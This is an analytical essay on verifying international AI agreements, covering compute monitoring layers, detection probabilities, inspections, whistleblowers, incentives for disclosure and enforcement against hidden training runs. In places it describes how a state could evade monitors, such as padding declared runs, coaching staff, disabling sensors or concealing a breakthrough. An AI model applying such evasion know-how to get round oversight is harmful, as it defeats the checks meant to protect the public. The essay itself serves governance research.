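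Monitors can count chips, but it is much harder to estimate how much compute a state would need to build a decisive AI system. The IAEA can treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb because the amount needed depends on physics and stays roughly constant. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, and it falls whenever researchers improve their methods. A state may also start from a finished model, which would further reduce the time it needs. Monitors would therefore have to track the chips each state could connect, the efficiency of its best methods and the quality of its unreleased models. Laboratories guard the last two most closely, so any published "AI breakout time" would be a wide range.

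### How much warning would monitors get?

Suppose monitors have a 10% chance of detecting a secret project in any month, and their governments need two months to respond. The chance of missing a 12-month project entirely is 0.9^12, or 28%, so monitors would detect it 72% of the time. But detection in the last two months would be too late for the governments to respond before the project is complete.

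| | 12-month project | 3-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors detect it before it is complete | 72% | 27% |
| They detect it with two months left for a response | 65% | 10% |
| They also need a month to confirm what they found | 61% | 0% |

The 3-month project is much harder to stop, and taking a month to confirm a detection removes any chance of stopping it. Governments could improve the odds by investing in better monitoring or preparing a faster response. If there is no delay for confirmation, doubling the monthly chance of detection raises the chance of useful warning of the 3-month project from 10% to 20%, while cutting the response time from two months to one raises it to 19%. Better detection helps much more than a faster response against the 12-month project, giving an 89% chance of useful warning compared with 69%.

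### Waiting for a report or watching from the start

An agreement could require each government to report its own breakthroughs, but this would rely on the government with the most to gain from silence. That government might not even need to lie, because early results are often ambiguous and officials could keep asking for one more test until the system was ready. Self-reporting would be little burden in years without a breakthrough, since nobody would have to install sensors or admit inspectors.

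Continuous monitoring starts long before anyone knows who will be ahead. Suppose the researchers on the 12-month project realise in month nine that they have a breakthrough. If the regime relies only on their government's duty to report, rivals get three months of warning, and only if the government reports honestly. If monitors have been watching since the first month, there is a 61% chance that they have noticed the project by then. The government gains less by concealing the result if its rivals already know about the project.

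Governments also find monitoring easier to accept while each thinks the other might make a breakthrough first. Once the sensors are in place, a leader that wants secrecy has to remove them or falsify their readings, and rivals may notice the attempt. The disadvantage is that continuous monitoring collects years of data about ordinary work, most of it unrelated to a breakthrough.

Daley's agreement requires both advance declarations and monitoring during the run. Monitors only have to notice that a laboratory is doing something it did not declare, which is much easier to do in time than recognising a breakthrough.

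### Six layers of monitoring

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, is one of the most detailed proposals for such checks. It deals with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The monitors' main tasks are to check that the declared models came from the declared computing, that the models have the properties their owners claim, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

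The proposal has six layers, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if fully developed. Governments would use several together, so that a cheater who defeated one would still have to get past the others.

| Layer | How it works | Can states use it now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Only basic versions; some existing chips may need replacing | A supplier could have hidden a back door in the chip |
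| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | No, though engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place | No, though engineers could add them to existing sites | Technical problems remain unsolved |
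| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Yes | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Yes | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes | It is hard to prove the findings to anyone else |

Sensors could help reveal computing that a data centre's owner has not declared. Suppose the owner says the centre spent March training one model, and power meter readings suggest that it used 1,000 units of computing. The owner gives the training records to a small group of computers that both sides trust. These computers repeat randomly chosen parts of the training, check that the results match, and estimate that the whole run needed 700 units. The owner then has to account for the other 300.

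A cheater could claim that its chips had simply run inefficiently, or pad the declared run with useless work to cover the gap. Catching this would require estimating how efficiently a site should run and spotting code designed to fool the check. Baker and colleagues list both among the problems researchers still have to solve. They found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but those answers still have to be turned into devices that can survive a determined attack by a state.

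If the six layers were independent, they could together give a good chance of warning even if each were weak. Suppose each has a 5% chance of detecting a secret project in a given month. The three that rely on people would together have a 14% chance, and all six a 26% chance. If responding takes two months, the chance of detecting a 12-month project in time would rise from 79% with those three layers to 95% with all six. These figures are too high for the layers that rely on people, because the same security service could weaken all three by frightening whistleblowers, coaching staff before interviews and hunting for foreign spies.

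Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. That effort would include building simple monitoring devices for data centres, and a jointly checked data centre where each side's secret records could be analysed without either side seeing them. On whether states could verify agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which come fairly close to warning of a sudden breakthrough, they answer "no" today and only "maybe" after five years.

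Their forecast is more encouraging than it first appears because they assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread efficiently across many sites. But five years is a long time in this field, and a breakthrough in the next two years would have to be detected mainly by people and spies, with some help from satellites and basic power measurements.

### A limit of 16 chips

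Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. Scher also contributed to the Harack report, but the two assessments differ, mostly because the teams expect states to tolerate different levels of intrusion. Harack and colleagues want methods that protect even military and intelligence secrets. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then switch to less intrusive devices inside the chips once engineers had developed them.

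The proposal is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, which goes far beyond a duty to warn. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to facilities far smaller than the giant data centres of leading companies.

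The limit is this low to keep unmonitored owners far from the ban. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the upper one. A monitored site with 100,000 H100s could reach the upper threshold in seven hours. Monthly visits would be almost useless there, so the inspectors would have to stay on site.

Under the proposal, inspectors would also look for new ideas by checking that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research. These checks might catch an algorithmic breakthrough when its inventors tried it on a larger scale, which counting chips cannot do. Interviews and whistleblowers would help too, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

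States that wanted only warning could adopt the low limit and require owners to register their chips without banning large training runs. The check on methods would be harder to adopt, because an agreement that allows research, unlike a ban, also allows new methods. A new method may be the most valuable thing a laboratory owns, and showing it to inspectors could give away its lead.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose, and that further progress in AI would make it less effective. Even on its first day, states would still have the powerful models they had already trained. A state that broke the agreement could start from those models, so it would be much closer to a decisive system than one would expect from the limits on new training.

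### Making a breakout impossible to miss

The American consultants of 1946 first tried to design an inspection system, but decided that inspection alone would not work. If governments controlled dangerous nuclear plants, inspectors would always be trying to work out what they intended. The consultants instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous plants itself. Nations could keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors.

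The consultants accepted that the Authority could not have defended a plant against the country around it. Their main protection was to spread the plants among many countries, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants of their own. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also describes a seizure as "an instantaneous dramatic danger signal". No government could take over an international plant by accident or describe the takeover as routine research, so other countries would not have to spend months confirming what had happened.

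The plan would also have slowed a dash for the bomb. The Authority would keep stockpiles small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. Detecting and confirming the seizure would take almost no time, leaving about a year to respond.

The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present it to the United Nations, changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected his version. The original would have had problems too. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted that American plants and knowledge would stay in the United States for much of the transition, so if the plan collapsed early, the United States would be in a stronger position than other countries.

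States could copy the idea by putting the largest AI data centres under joint control and spreading them between countries. If a government expelled the foreign staff, the other states would know at once. But they would not get a year of delay, because a seized data centre is ready to use. A government with 100,000 H100s could finish the run in the earlier example in 145 days, or 48 with the better method. If the centre already held a nearly finished model, the government might only need to copy the file.

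Engineers might restore some of the delay with chips that stopped working unless both sides regularly renewed a code. This would require new hardware, and the host government would physically possess the chips while it tried to break the lock.

### When a government refuses access

States can get part of the same benefit without joint ownership by treating a sudden refusal of access as a danger signal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that negotiators could define non-cooperation as a breach of procedure, and that monitors could presume it hides a more serious breach, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The advantage is speed, because if a government switches off an agreed sensor, its rivals know that same day, even if they don't know what it is doing.

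As the Iraqi case showed, a refusal is strong evidence of guilt only if innocent states rarely refuse. This matters even more when a secret project already seems unlikely. Suppose the chance of a secret project is 5%, and a guilty state would refuse a given visit 90% of the time. A refusal raises the chance of guilt to 83% if an innocent state would refuse 1% of the time, but only to 14% if it would refuse 30% of the time.

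Negotiators can therefore make a refusal stronger evidence of concealment by requesting less intrusive inspections. Few honest governments would object to a sealed power meter that inspectors had read every week for years, but many would object to a first request to search a military laboratory, particularly in a crisis. The rules could also let a worried government offer an alternative, such as a visit two days later while the meters kept running. A guilty government would agree to the later visit only if it believed it could hide the project in those two days.

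Governments might also turn inspectors away for trivial reasons in quiet years, so that a refusal near a breakthrough would attract no attention. A yearly limit on refusals would make this harder.

### Schelling's observers

In *Arms Control* (1960), Schelling proposed a Special Surveillance Force that could confirm or dispel a suspicion within hours. Its members would watch the enemy's behaviour at the enemy's own invitation and report home instantly. Schelling had in mind a crisis like the one between his householder and burglar, in which both sides might wait if each could see that the other was not about to attack.

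Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, explains that observers have to be in place before an alarm because there may be no time afterwards to choose inspectors, brief them and fly them in. He imagined Russians living at strategic points around the United States, a few hours from anywhere they might need to look. The two governments would also have to agree in advance whom to call and what evidence each could demand.

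An observer force for AI might consist of a few Chinese engineers living near the main American data centres, and a few Americans living near the Chinese ones. They would normally have no right to enter. If Beijing suspected a secret training run, Washington could invite the Chinese engineers to inspect the data centre. They could quickly confirm that a hall was empty or that its chips were switched off. If the chips were running, the engineers would need measuring equipment that both sides had already inspected to tell whether they were serving customers or training a decisive system.

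Inviting observers might appeal to governments that would never accept permanent inspectors. Schelling noted that a state may want its rival to know the truth, because a rival that overestimates it will build more weapons and force it to spend more in turn. But it is hard for the state to prove its weakness without giving away targets. Invited observers would help an innocent government under suspicion. They would not catch a guilty one, because it would not invite them, although its rival would learn something from the lack of an invitation.

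### One alarm is weak evidence

Monitors will sometimes raise the alarm when there is no secret project. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state has one, and the monitoring system raises an alarm in 80% of cases with a project and 10% of cases without one. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a project, and 40 of those would set off the alarm. But 95 of the 950 cases without a project would set it off too, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be real.

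A second alarm from an independent system of the same quality raises the probability of a breakthrough to about 77%. If the second system finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. By the earlier calculation, a government that thought missing a breakthrough was four times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project would attack at 20%. A single alarm would push the probability above that threshold and an all-clear from the second system would bring it back below, so a few days of checking could prevent a needless attack.

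A second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. A new cooling system that makes a data centre look busier on the power meter may also make it look busier in infrared satellite images. Suppose half of the innocent cases that set off the first system also set off the second. The chance of a real project when both raise an alarm is then only 40%. A report from an employee would be a better second check than another sensor, because whatever caused a false alarm in the first sensor is unlikely to have misled the employee.

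False alarms also accumulate. If monitors check an innocent state every month and each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the state has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Schelling worried that a warning network designed to reassure both sides might produce too many false alarms. Governments that had investigated dozens of false alarms might react slowly to a real one. If they had instead become convinced that a breakthrough was near, they might react too fast. If they put the prior chance of a secret project at 20% instead of 5%, the same single alarm would raise it to 67%, whether the higher prior came from good intelligence or only from fear.

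### Better monitoring can also be better spying

Better sensors and analysis should reduce both missed projects and false alarms. Daley objects that they would also help a rival learn things unrelated to compliance. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and purchases, and store the data until it had an AI system able to extract more from it.

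In Daley's view, better sensors can make an agreement harder to reach because they create problems that reinforce each other. A state that fears what a rival might infer from its data will hand over less. The rival is then less certain that the state is complying, so it demands more access, which makes the state more fearful. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining uncertainty and insist on a higher standard.

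He calls his remedy filterability. The equipment should separate the fact that matters, such as whether a run stayed within its declared size, from everything else, instead of relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore the secrets they come across. The inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. A sealed device in a data centre might read detailed records but send out only a "yes" or a "no".

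Even yes-or-no answers can leak a lot. If a monitor could choose a new threshold each time and ask whether a site had used more compute than that, ten answers would place the site's use in one of 1,024 bands. If the monitor asked the same question every day, the answers would reveal when each large run began and ended. Daley therefore wants experts to test what repeated questions reveal, and what a rival could learn by combining the answers with other data. He points to recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown it would work across a whole regime against a hostile state. Reducing these leaks also cannot stop a rival's spies from learning the same things elsewhere.

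Filtering what a monitoring device reports also reduces the warning it can give. A device that reports only whether a run is too large will not show that the laboratory has started using an unfamiliar method. The more narrowly the parties define what the device may report, the more likely it is that a breakthrough will take a form the device will not report.

### Three inspections or seven?

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recalls that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground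 tests.

Neither number of inspections, three or seven, could have come from science alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a year brought 100 suspicious tremors and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. If seismologists could first narrow the list to ten, including the test, the chances would be 30% and 70%. The value of four extra visits therefore depended heavily on how good the instruments were, and each visit also gave the Americans another opportunity to spy. Weighing the risk of missing a test against the risk of spying was a political decision.

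Politicians debating a nuclear test ban could also choose which uncertainty to emphasise. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and argued that any chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret and how much a cheater would lose if caught. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has noted the suspicion that such objections are sometimes a cover for opposing an agreement, but adds that most arms control proposals also raise genuine doubts about verification.

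Schelling, writing during the test-ban talks, noted that the cavity method of hiding nuclear tests had come to light between two conferences. He thought that even if experts had solved it at once, negotiators should have expected someone to find another loophole the next year. AI negotiators would face this more often, because new training methods appear every few months. They would have to agree on how large a secret training run monitors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability, and revisit those terms whenever the methods changed.

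Joint experiments could settle some of these arguments before governments commit to a position. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI specialists would have to work in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national trials or unofficial meetings. They would test what each device could detect, what information it exposed and how soon it gave warning.

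## How could disclosure be made the better choice at the decisive moment?

A government that has just made a breakthrough can compare what it expects to gain by hiding it with what it expects to gain by reporting it. Suppose that successful concealment is worth 100, being caught is worth −50, and disclosure is worth 60. If the chance of being caught is 30%, the expected value of concealment is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50, or 55, so the government does better to disclose.

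Suppose instead that disclosure carries a 20% risk of an attack, which would turn the gain of 60 into a loss of 50. Disclosure is then worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 38, less than the 55 from concealment. Without the risk of attack, disclosure was ahead by only 5, so even a risk of about 4.5% would make the two choices equal.

| Risk of attack after disclosure | Value of disclosure | Chance of getting caught above which disclosure is better |
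|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 27% |
| 5% | 54.5 | 30% |
| 10% | 49 | 34% |
| 20% | 38 | 41% |
| 40% | 16 | 56% |

If negotiators could not reduce the 20% risk of attack, they would have to compensate by raising the reward for disclosure from 60 to about 81, the penalty for getting caught from 50 to about 107, or the chance of detection from 30% to about 41%. These changes would still be too small if officials thought the capability was decisive and valued successful concealment at 200. Concealment would then be worth 125, more than twice the 60 that disclosure would be worth without any risk of attack.

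Most of the possible rewards and protections are promises about what governments will do later. A breakthrough can change which government is able to force the other to keep its word, so a promise both sides meant may stop being worth keeping. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### A share of the benefits

Rivals could guarantee that a state that discloses a breakthrough will get a share of whatever the technology earns, including what they later earn from their own versions. The state would have to share its earnings with them too, or they would have little reason to leave it alone. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other countries to their proposed halt by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The AI Futures Project writes in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that its proposed US–China deal is meant to lead to a peaceful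 world with several powers, in which people share the benefits of AI widely.

Neither side can easily guarantee its half of such a bargain, because no court could enforce it against either government. If the disclosure helps the rivals catch up, they no longer need the leader's cooperation and may stop paying. If the leader finishes a decisive system first, nobody can make it share.

Paying the leader in instalments would help. Suppose it receives 60 in twelve monthly payments of 5, and each month gives its rivals a little more in return, such as test results or access to the system for their hospitals. If either side stops, the other loses about a month's worth. This suits benefits that arrive gradually, like market access or chip deliveries, but not a capability that arrives all at once, because a leader one step away from it will give up the remaining payments if that step is worth more.

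### A promise not to attack

A rival is most tempted to break a promise not to attack just after a disclosure. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that rivals would have to attack a superintelligence project before the system was finished, because they could no longer deter the owner of a system that gave a decisive advantage. They think a government might risk a limited strike with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that fear of nuclear war would keep the conflict small.

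A government that reports its project is three months from completion also reveals how long a rival has left to attack. Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian sites that international inspectors had visited, so a cautious government will want more than a verbal assurance that it won't be attacked.

The leader could make the rival's promise not to attack more believable by inviting the rival's engineers to live at the disclosed site, where a missile strike would kill them too. Their presence would not protect the site against a cyberattack. Visibly stopping work would also help, because the rival would no longer have a deadline to beat. The promise has to cover only projects that states disclose themselves. If rivals are just as likely to attack a disclosed project as one they discover, the promise gives states no reason to disclose.

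### A joint pause

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a pause could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might require years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They might also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused.

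A coordinated slowdown already has some support. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying such measures. Neither the letter nor the recommendation commits any government to act.

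A pause also preserves whatever lead exists when it starts. If the leader is three months from finishing and its rival is nine, they will still be three and nine months away after a two-year pause. The rival will want time to catch up, and the leader will not want to give up its six-month lead. At any point during the pause, the leader could also abandon it and finish three months later, or perhaps one month later if its researchers had kept improving their methods on paper. It could offer to delete the unfinished model, but inspectors could not confirm that no copy remained.

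Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think states face a trust dilemma. They argue that a race to superintelligence could end in war, loss of control of the system, or the concentration of power inside the winning country. Each state would rather that both held back, and races only because it expects the other to race. If they are right, winning in secret in the invented example would be worth less than 60, perhaps 50. The state would then disclose even if nobody could catch it, provided it trusted its rival to hold back too.

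This is a good argument for agreeing on a pause early. It is less convincing after a breakthrough, because researchers who have just succeeded may think they can control the system, and officials who are about to win may worry less about a long race.

### Shared control of the new system

Instead of stopping, the two governments could control the finished system together. If the system needed a key from each government to run, either could veto a use it considered dangerous. They might agree to let the system design medicines but not search for weaknesses in military networks. The leader would lose most of the breakthrough's military value, which may have been the main reason to hide it.

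The arrangement would need protection against a government seizing the computers. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction". The two sides would place or build large data centres so that neither could gain a decisive advantage by seizing them. If the deal collapsed, the chips could be disabled or destroyed.

This proposal relies less on goodwill than the others. Its serious gap is that destroying the chips would not destroy a copy of the model already moved elsewhere. The threat could also make a crisis worse, because a government that expected to lose its data centres might rush to use them first. And two keys are of limited use if the laboratory that trained the system secretly made it loyal to one side.

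### Making all AI research visible

A more radical approach tries to prevent a secret lead from forming. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, recommends "total research transparency". Almost all the algorithms, code, experiments and training runs of the leading AI projects would be visible immediately to both governments and the public, including academics and competing companies.

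Companies would train models and run experiments only in special research data centres, which would work roughly as follows:

1. A sealed database holds the model weights, some training data and other sensitive material. Nobody can view it directly.
2. A second database holds everything else, including code and the models' written reasoning. Anyone can ask for material from it.
3. A limit of about one megabyte per second applies to all outgoing data. Users bid for this capacity, and everything that leaves also goes into a public database.
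4. American and Chinese auditors, with monitoring devices, make sure that the companies log what they do.
5. Outsiders can buy computing time and run experiments on the same terms as the companies' own researchers.

The limit on outgoing data protects the weights. Even a thief who had the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, and would have to disguise it because every part would appear in public. Separate data centres would run the approved models for customers.

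Under this system a company would gain little from a secret method, because competitors would see it as soon as it was tested. The plan's example is models that reason in numbers people cannot read instead of in written language. Many researchers think this would make AI less safe, but each company has a reason to try it in case another does. If companies could see each other's experiments, each could leave the method alone without fear that a competitor was secretly pursuing it.

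The plan compares total transparency with two more restrictive systems:

| System | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms expected to leak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everybody | About 67% | Secret projects can use what they read |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites, who send out partly censored reports | About 47% | A small group has to spot every mistake |
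| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave the site or communicate with anyone outside | About 14% | Everybody else has to trust the auditors |

These percentages are guesses that the AI Futures Project calls very rough, and it would like security experts to produce better ones. It prefers total transparency because it worries more about badly designed regulation than about secret projects. A government that worried mainly about a rival's secret project could accept the same estimates and choose one of the other systems.

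Even if no one steals the weights, a hidden project could read everything the open projects published and share nothing in return, so it would have their best methods plus any it discovered itself. Plan A restricts algorithm research to leave such a project less to copy.

Publication could also help people misuse AI. If somebody discovered a way to build a dangerous system on modest hardware, the method would be public before anyone had decided whether it should be, and governments could not withdraw it afterwards.

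Military secrecy may be the hardest obstacle. Daley expects commercial and military work to share the same chips, in which case public logs would reveal military work as well as the state of a country's AI research. If governments exempted military work, the exempt sites would be the obvious place to hide a breakthrough.

The AI Futures Project itself expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the idea. Transparency could also leave everyone knowing less. The project warns that if companies could not hide the results, they might avoid research that could make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour.

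A Planned Obsolescence blog post by an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, supports total transparency but calls it "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Current practice is far from total transparency. When METR studied the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, it had to justify each question in advance. It could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and the companies could censor what they had shared. The post predicts a more limited system of outside auditors, some of them working inside the companies.

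*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* suggests a compromise in which states publish their alignment methods but keep secret the methods that make AI more powerful. It concedes that some techniques both improve alignment and make AI more powerful. Sharing alignment methods could make an accident less likely, but a state could publish all of them and still conceal a breakthrough.

### Protecting insiders who report

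An insider can raise the chance of detection without exposing a whole country's research. In the example with a 20% risk of attack, disclosure becomes the better choice once the chance of detection is above 41%. If sensors and spies provide a 30% chance, an independent 16% chance that somebody on the project reports it would make up the difference. By the earlier estimates, a project would have that chance of being reported within a year if 200 people understood it, but a far smaller chance if only 20 did.

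*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considered a system that relied on whistleblowers alone. Such a system would be cheap, but whistleblowers are more useful alongside sensors, which can help inspectors check a whistleblower's claims.

Insiders need legal protection before they can report safely. In most countries, telling a foreigner about a classified project is a serious crime, and many employees have also signed secrecy agreements. Each government would have to legalize reports made through the agreed channel, even those that reveal state secrets. The channel should lead directly to the inspectors, because an employee's own ministry might block a report that passed through it. Regular private interviews with many employees would also help, since colleagues could not tell who had said something important.

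Article IX of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research. The auditors would report to the treaty's Executive Council while keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible. An employee could talk to an auditor at work without having to contact a foreign embassy.

Asylum protects only people who can get out. The scientist who exposed the Soviet biological programme in 1989 defected during a trip abroad. A government that fears such a defection can take away its researchers' passports, keep their families at home and watch whom they meet. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but the inspectors had not used it when the war began four months later.

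Offers of asylum may also attract people with false stories. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented mobile germ-weapons laboratories that American officials then cited in their case for the 2003 war. Inspectors should therefore treat an insider's report as a reason to investigate, and reward the informant only for details that can be checked.

The difference between open and closed societies could make the agreement lopsided. Suppose the chance of getting caught is 41% in the United States but only 15% in China, because Chinese employees are less able to report. Concealment would then be worth 77.5 to Beijing, well above the 60 it would get from disclosure. Washington would probably ask for more sensors in China to compensate, and Beijing would object that it was being treated unequally.

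### After detection

Catching a cheater achieves little if nothing happens next. The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about this problem in *After Detection – What?* (1961). *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) calls Iklé's question the fundamental one about compliance with arms control. It remains open for AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, covers how to detect violations and leaves enforcement to later work.

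In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé argued that a government will not be deterred by the risk of detection unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh what it gains. He discussed four consequences:

- World opinion may turn against the violator.
- The injured country may respond politically.
- The injured country may take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement.
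- It may go beyond this and make the violator worse off.

World opinion can turn against a violator within days but is unlikely to outweigh a decisive capability. A political response, such as cancelling a trade deal, may hurt more but takes time to work. Restoring the earlier situation is especially hard in AI. If the violator has gained a year's lead, its rival must make up a year of research or set the violator's project back by a year. Going further could mean sabotage or war, which the rival may be unwilling to risk.

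The violator will take this reluctance into account. Suppose its rivals respond to only half of the violations they detect, and a violator that escapes punishment keeps the full 100. With a 30% chance of detection, concealment is then worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 50, or 77.5. The threatened penalty is the same, but it deters much less because the violator doubts it will be imposed.

### Automatic penalties or case-by-case decisions

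Automatic penalties are one way to remove that doubt. Daley proposes an agreement that would settle the response to a breach in advance, and suggests graduated consequences such as tighter inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. If these applied without a further vote, the accused government could not stall by arguing about whether anyone should respond, and its trading partners could not quietly overlook the breach to protect trade.

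An automatic rule risks punishing innocent states as reliably as guilty ones. In the earlier example of false alarms, only about 30% of single alarms were real, so if one alarm triggered a severe penalty, about 70% of those penalties would fall on innocent states. A state that knew the exact rule could also stay just within its limits.

Case-by-case decisions allow governments to weigh the evidence, but they also let other interests influence the response. Britain and the United States responded gently to the Soviet biological programme partly because they needed Gorbachev's help elsewhere. Deciding case by case also takes time, which a project close to completion can use to finish. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's deal "has no actual decision procedures".

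A sensible compromise would make the early steps automatic, because they are mild and easy to reverse. An unexplained discrepancy could trigger more frequent meter readings the same day and a request for access within three days. Refusing access could trigger a partial suspension of trade. Sabotage or any harsher response would require a decision by political leaders, who would have better evidence by then.

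The agreement also has to specify what happens if a suspected state confesses. A generous amnesty would encourage confessions but also make it safer to cheat. Suppose a state could always confess as soon as monitors became suspicious and still receive the full 60. With a 30% chance of suspicion, hiding the breakthrough and confessing only if suspected would bring an expected 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, compared with 60 for disclosing it at the start.

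At that level of detection, the agreement could keep a state honest only if confessing late meant losing more than 33. If monitoring were good enough to give a 50% chance of detection, the agreement could be more lenient and let a state that confessed keep a gain of just under 20, which is much better for the state than losing 50.

### Why a rival may withhold the evidence

A government that detects a violation may still keep it secret. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) examines how the United States handled what it knew about other countries' nuclear programmes. It finds that American leaders obscured a violation when they thought they could not reverse it and expected publicity to make other states break the rules too. Otherwise, they shared the information to reassure others and organise punishment.

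Publicizing one state's violation can lead other states to commit their own in two ways. They may learn that cheating is more common than they had thought, and so expect less disgrace if they cheat themselves. Or they may feel directly threatened by the violator and arm in response.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each violator does 20 units of harm to an enforcing state. If the state finds a violator and keeps quiet, it suffers 20 for certain. If it exposes the violator and the violator backs down, it suffers nothing. If the violator carries on, two other states start violating too, and the total harm is 60. The enforcing state should therefore publish only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of making the violator back down. That chance may be lowest when a project is almost complete, which is also when other states most need the warning.

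This finding probably applies less to a direct rivalry than to relations with third countries. If Beijing learned that Washington was about to gain a decisive capability, the danger would be too great for it to ignore the project for the sake of the agreement. But it might hide the news from other governments that host data centres, in case they started racing too. Carnegie and Carson warn that frequent concealment of this kind can undermine confidence in the regime's enforcement.

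A government may also withhold evidence to protect its spies. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) gives the example of Pakistan in 1978. The United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but officials kept the information to themselves, even though they recognised that publishing it would help to organise a collective response. In 1962, the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won strong support, but a CIA assessment the following year concluded that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

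Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A state could give it sensitive evidence, which the organisation could analyse and act on without publishing. This is harder in Daley's two-country agreement, because the United States and China would run the secretariat jointly. If Beijing handed over an intercepted message about an American project, American officials might see it and work out where it came from.

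The secretariat could partly solve this by using such evidence only to choose which sites to inspect. If it visited ten sites a year and chose eight of them at random, the host government could not be sure which visits had followed a tip. The evidence would not have to prove anything, because the inspectors would look for proof themselves.

### From a suspicious reading to disclosure or breakdown

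Suppose Daley's agreement is in force with these additions. Its designers expected monitors to have a 50% chance of catching a secret project, so they set the value of a late confession slightly below 20. An American laboratory then discovers a method that it expects to produce a decisive system in a single 90-day run. The run is above the threshold, so Washington should declare it. But officials think there is only a 20% chance that anyone will notice in time, which makes concealment worth at least 70, compared with 60 for an honest declaration. They let the laboratory start in secret.

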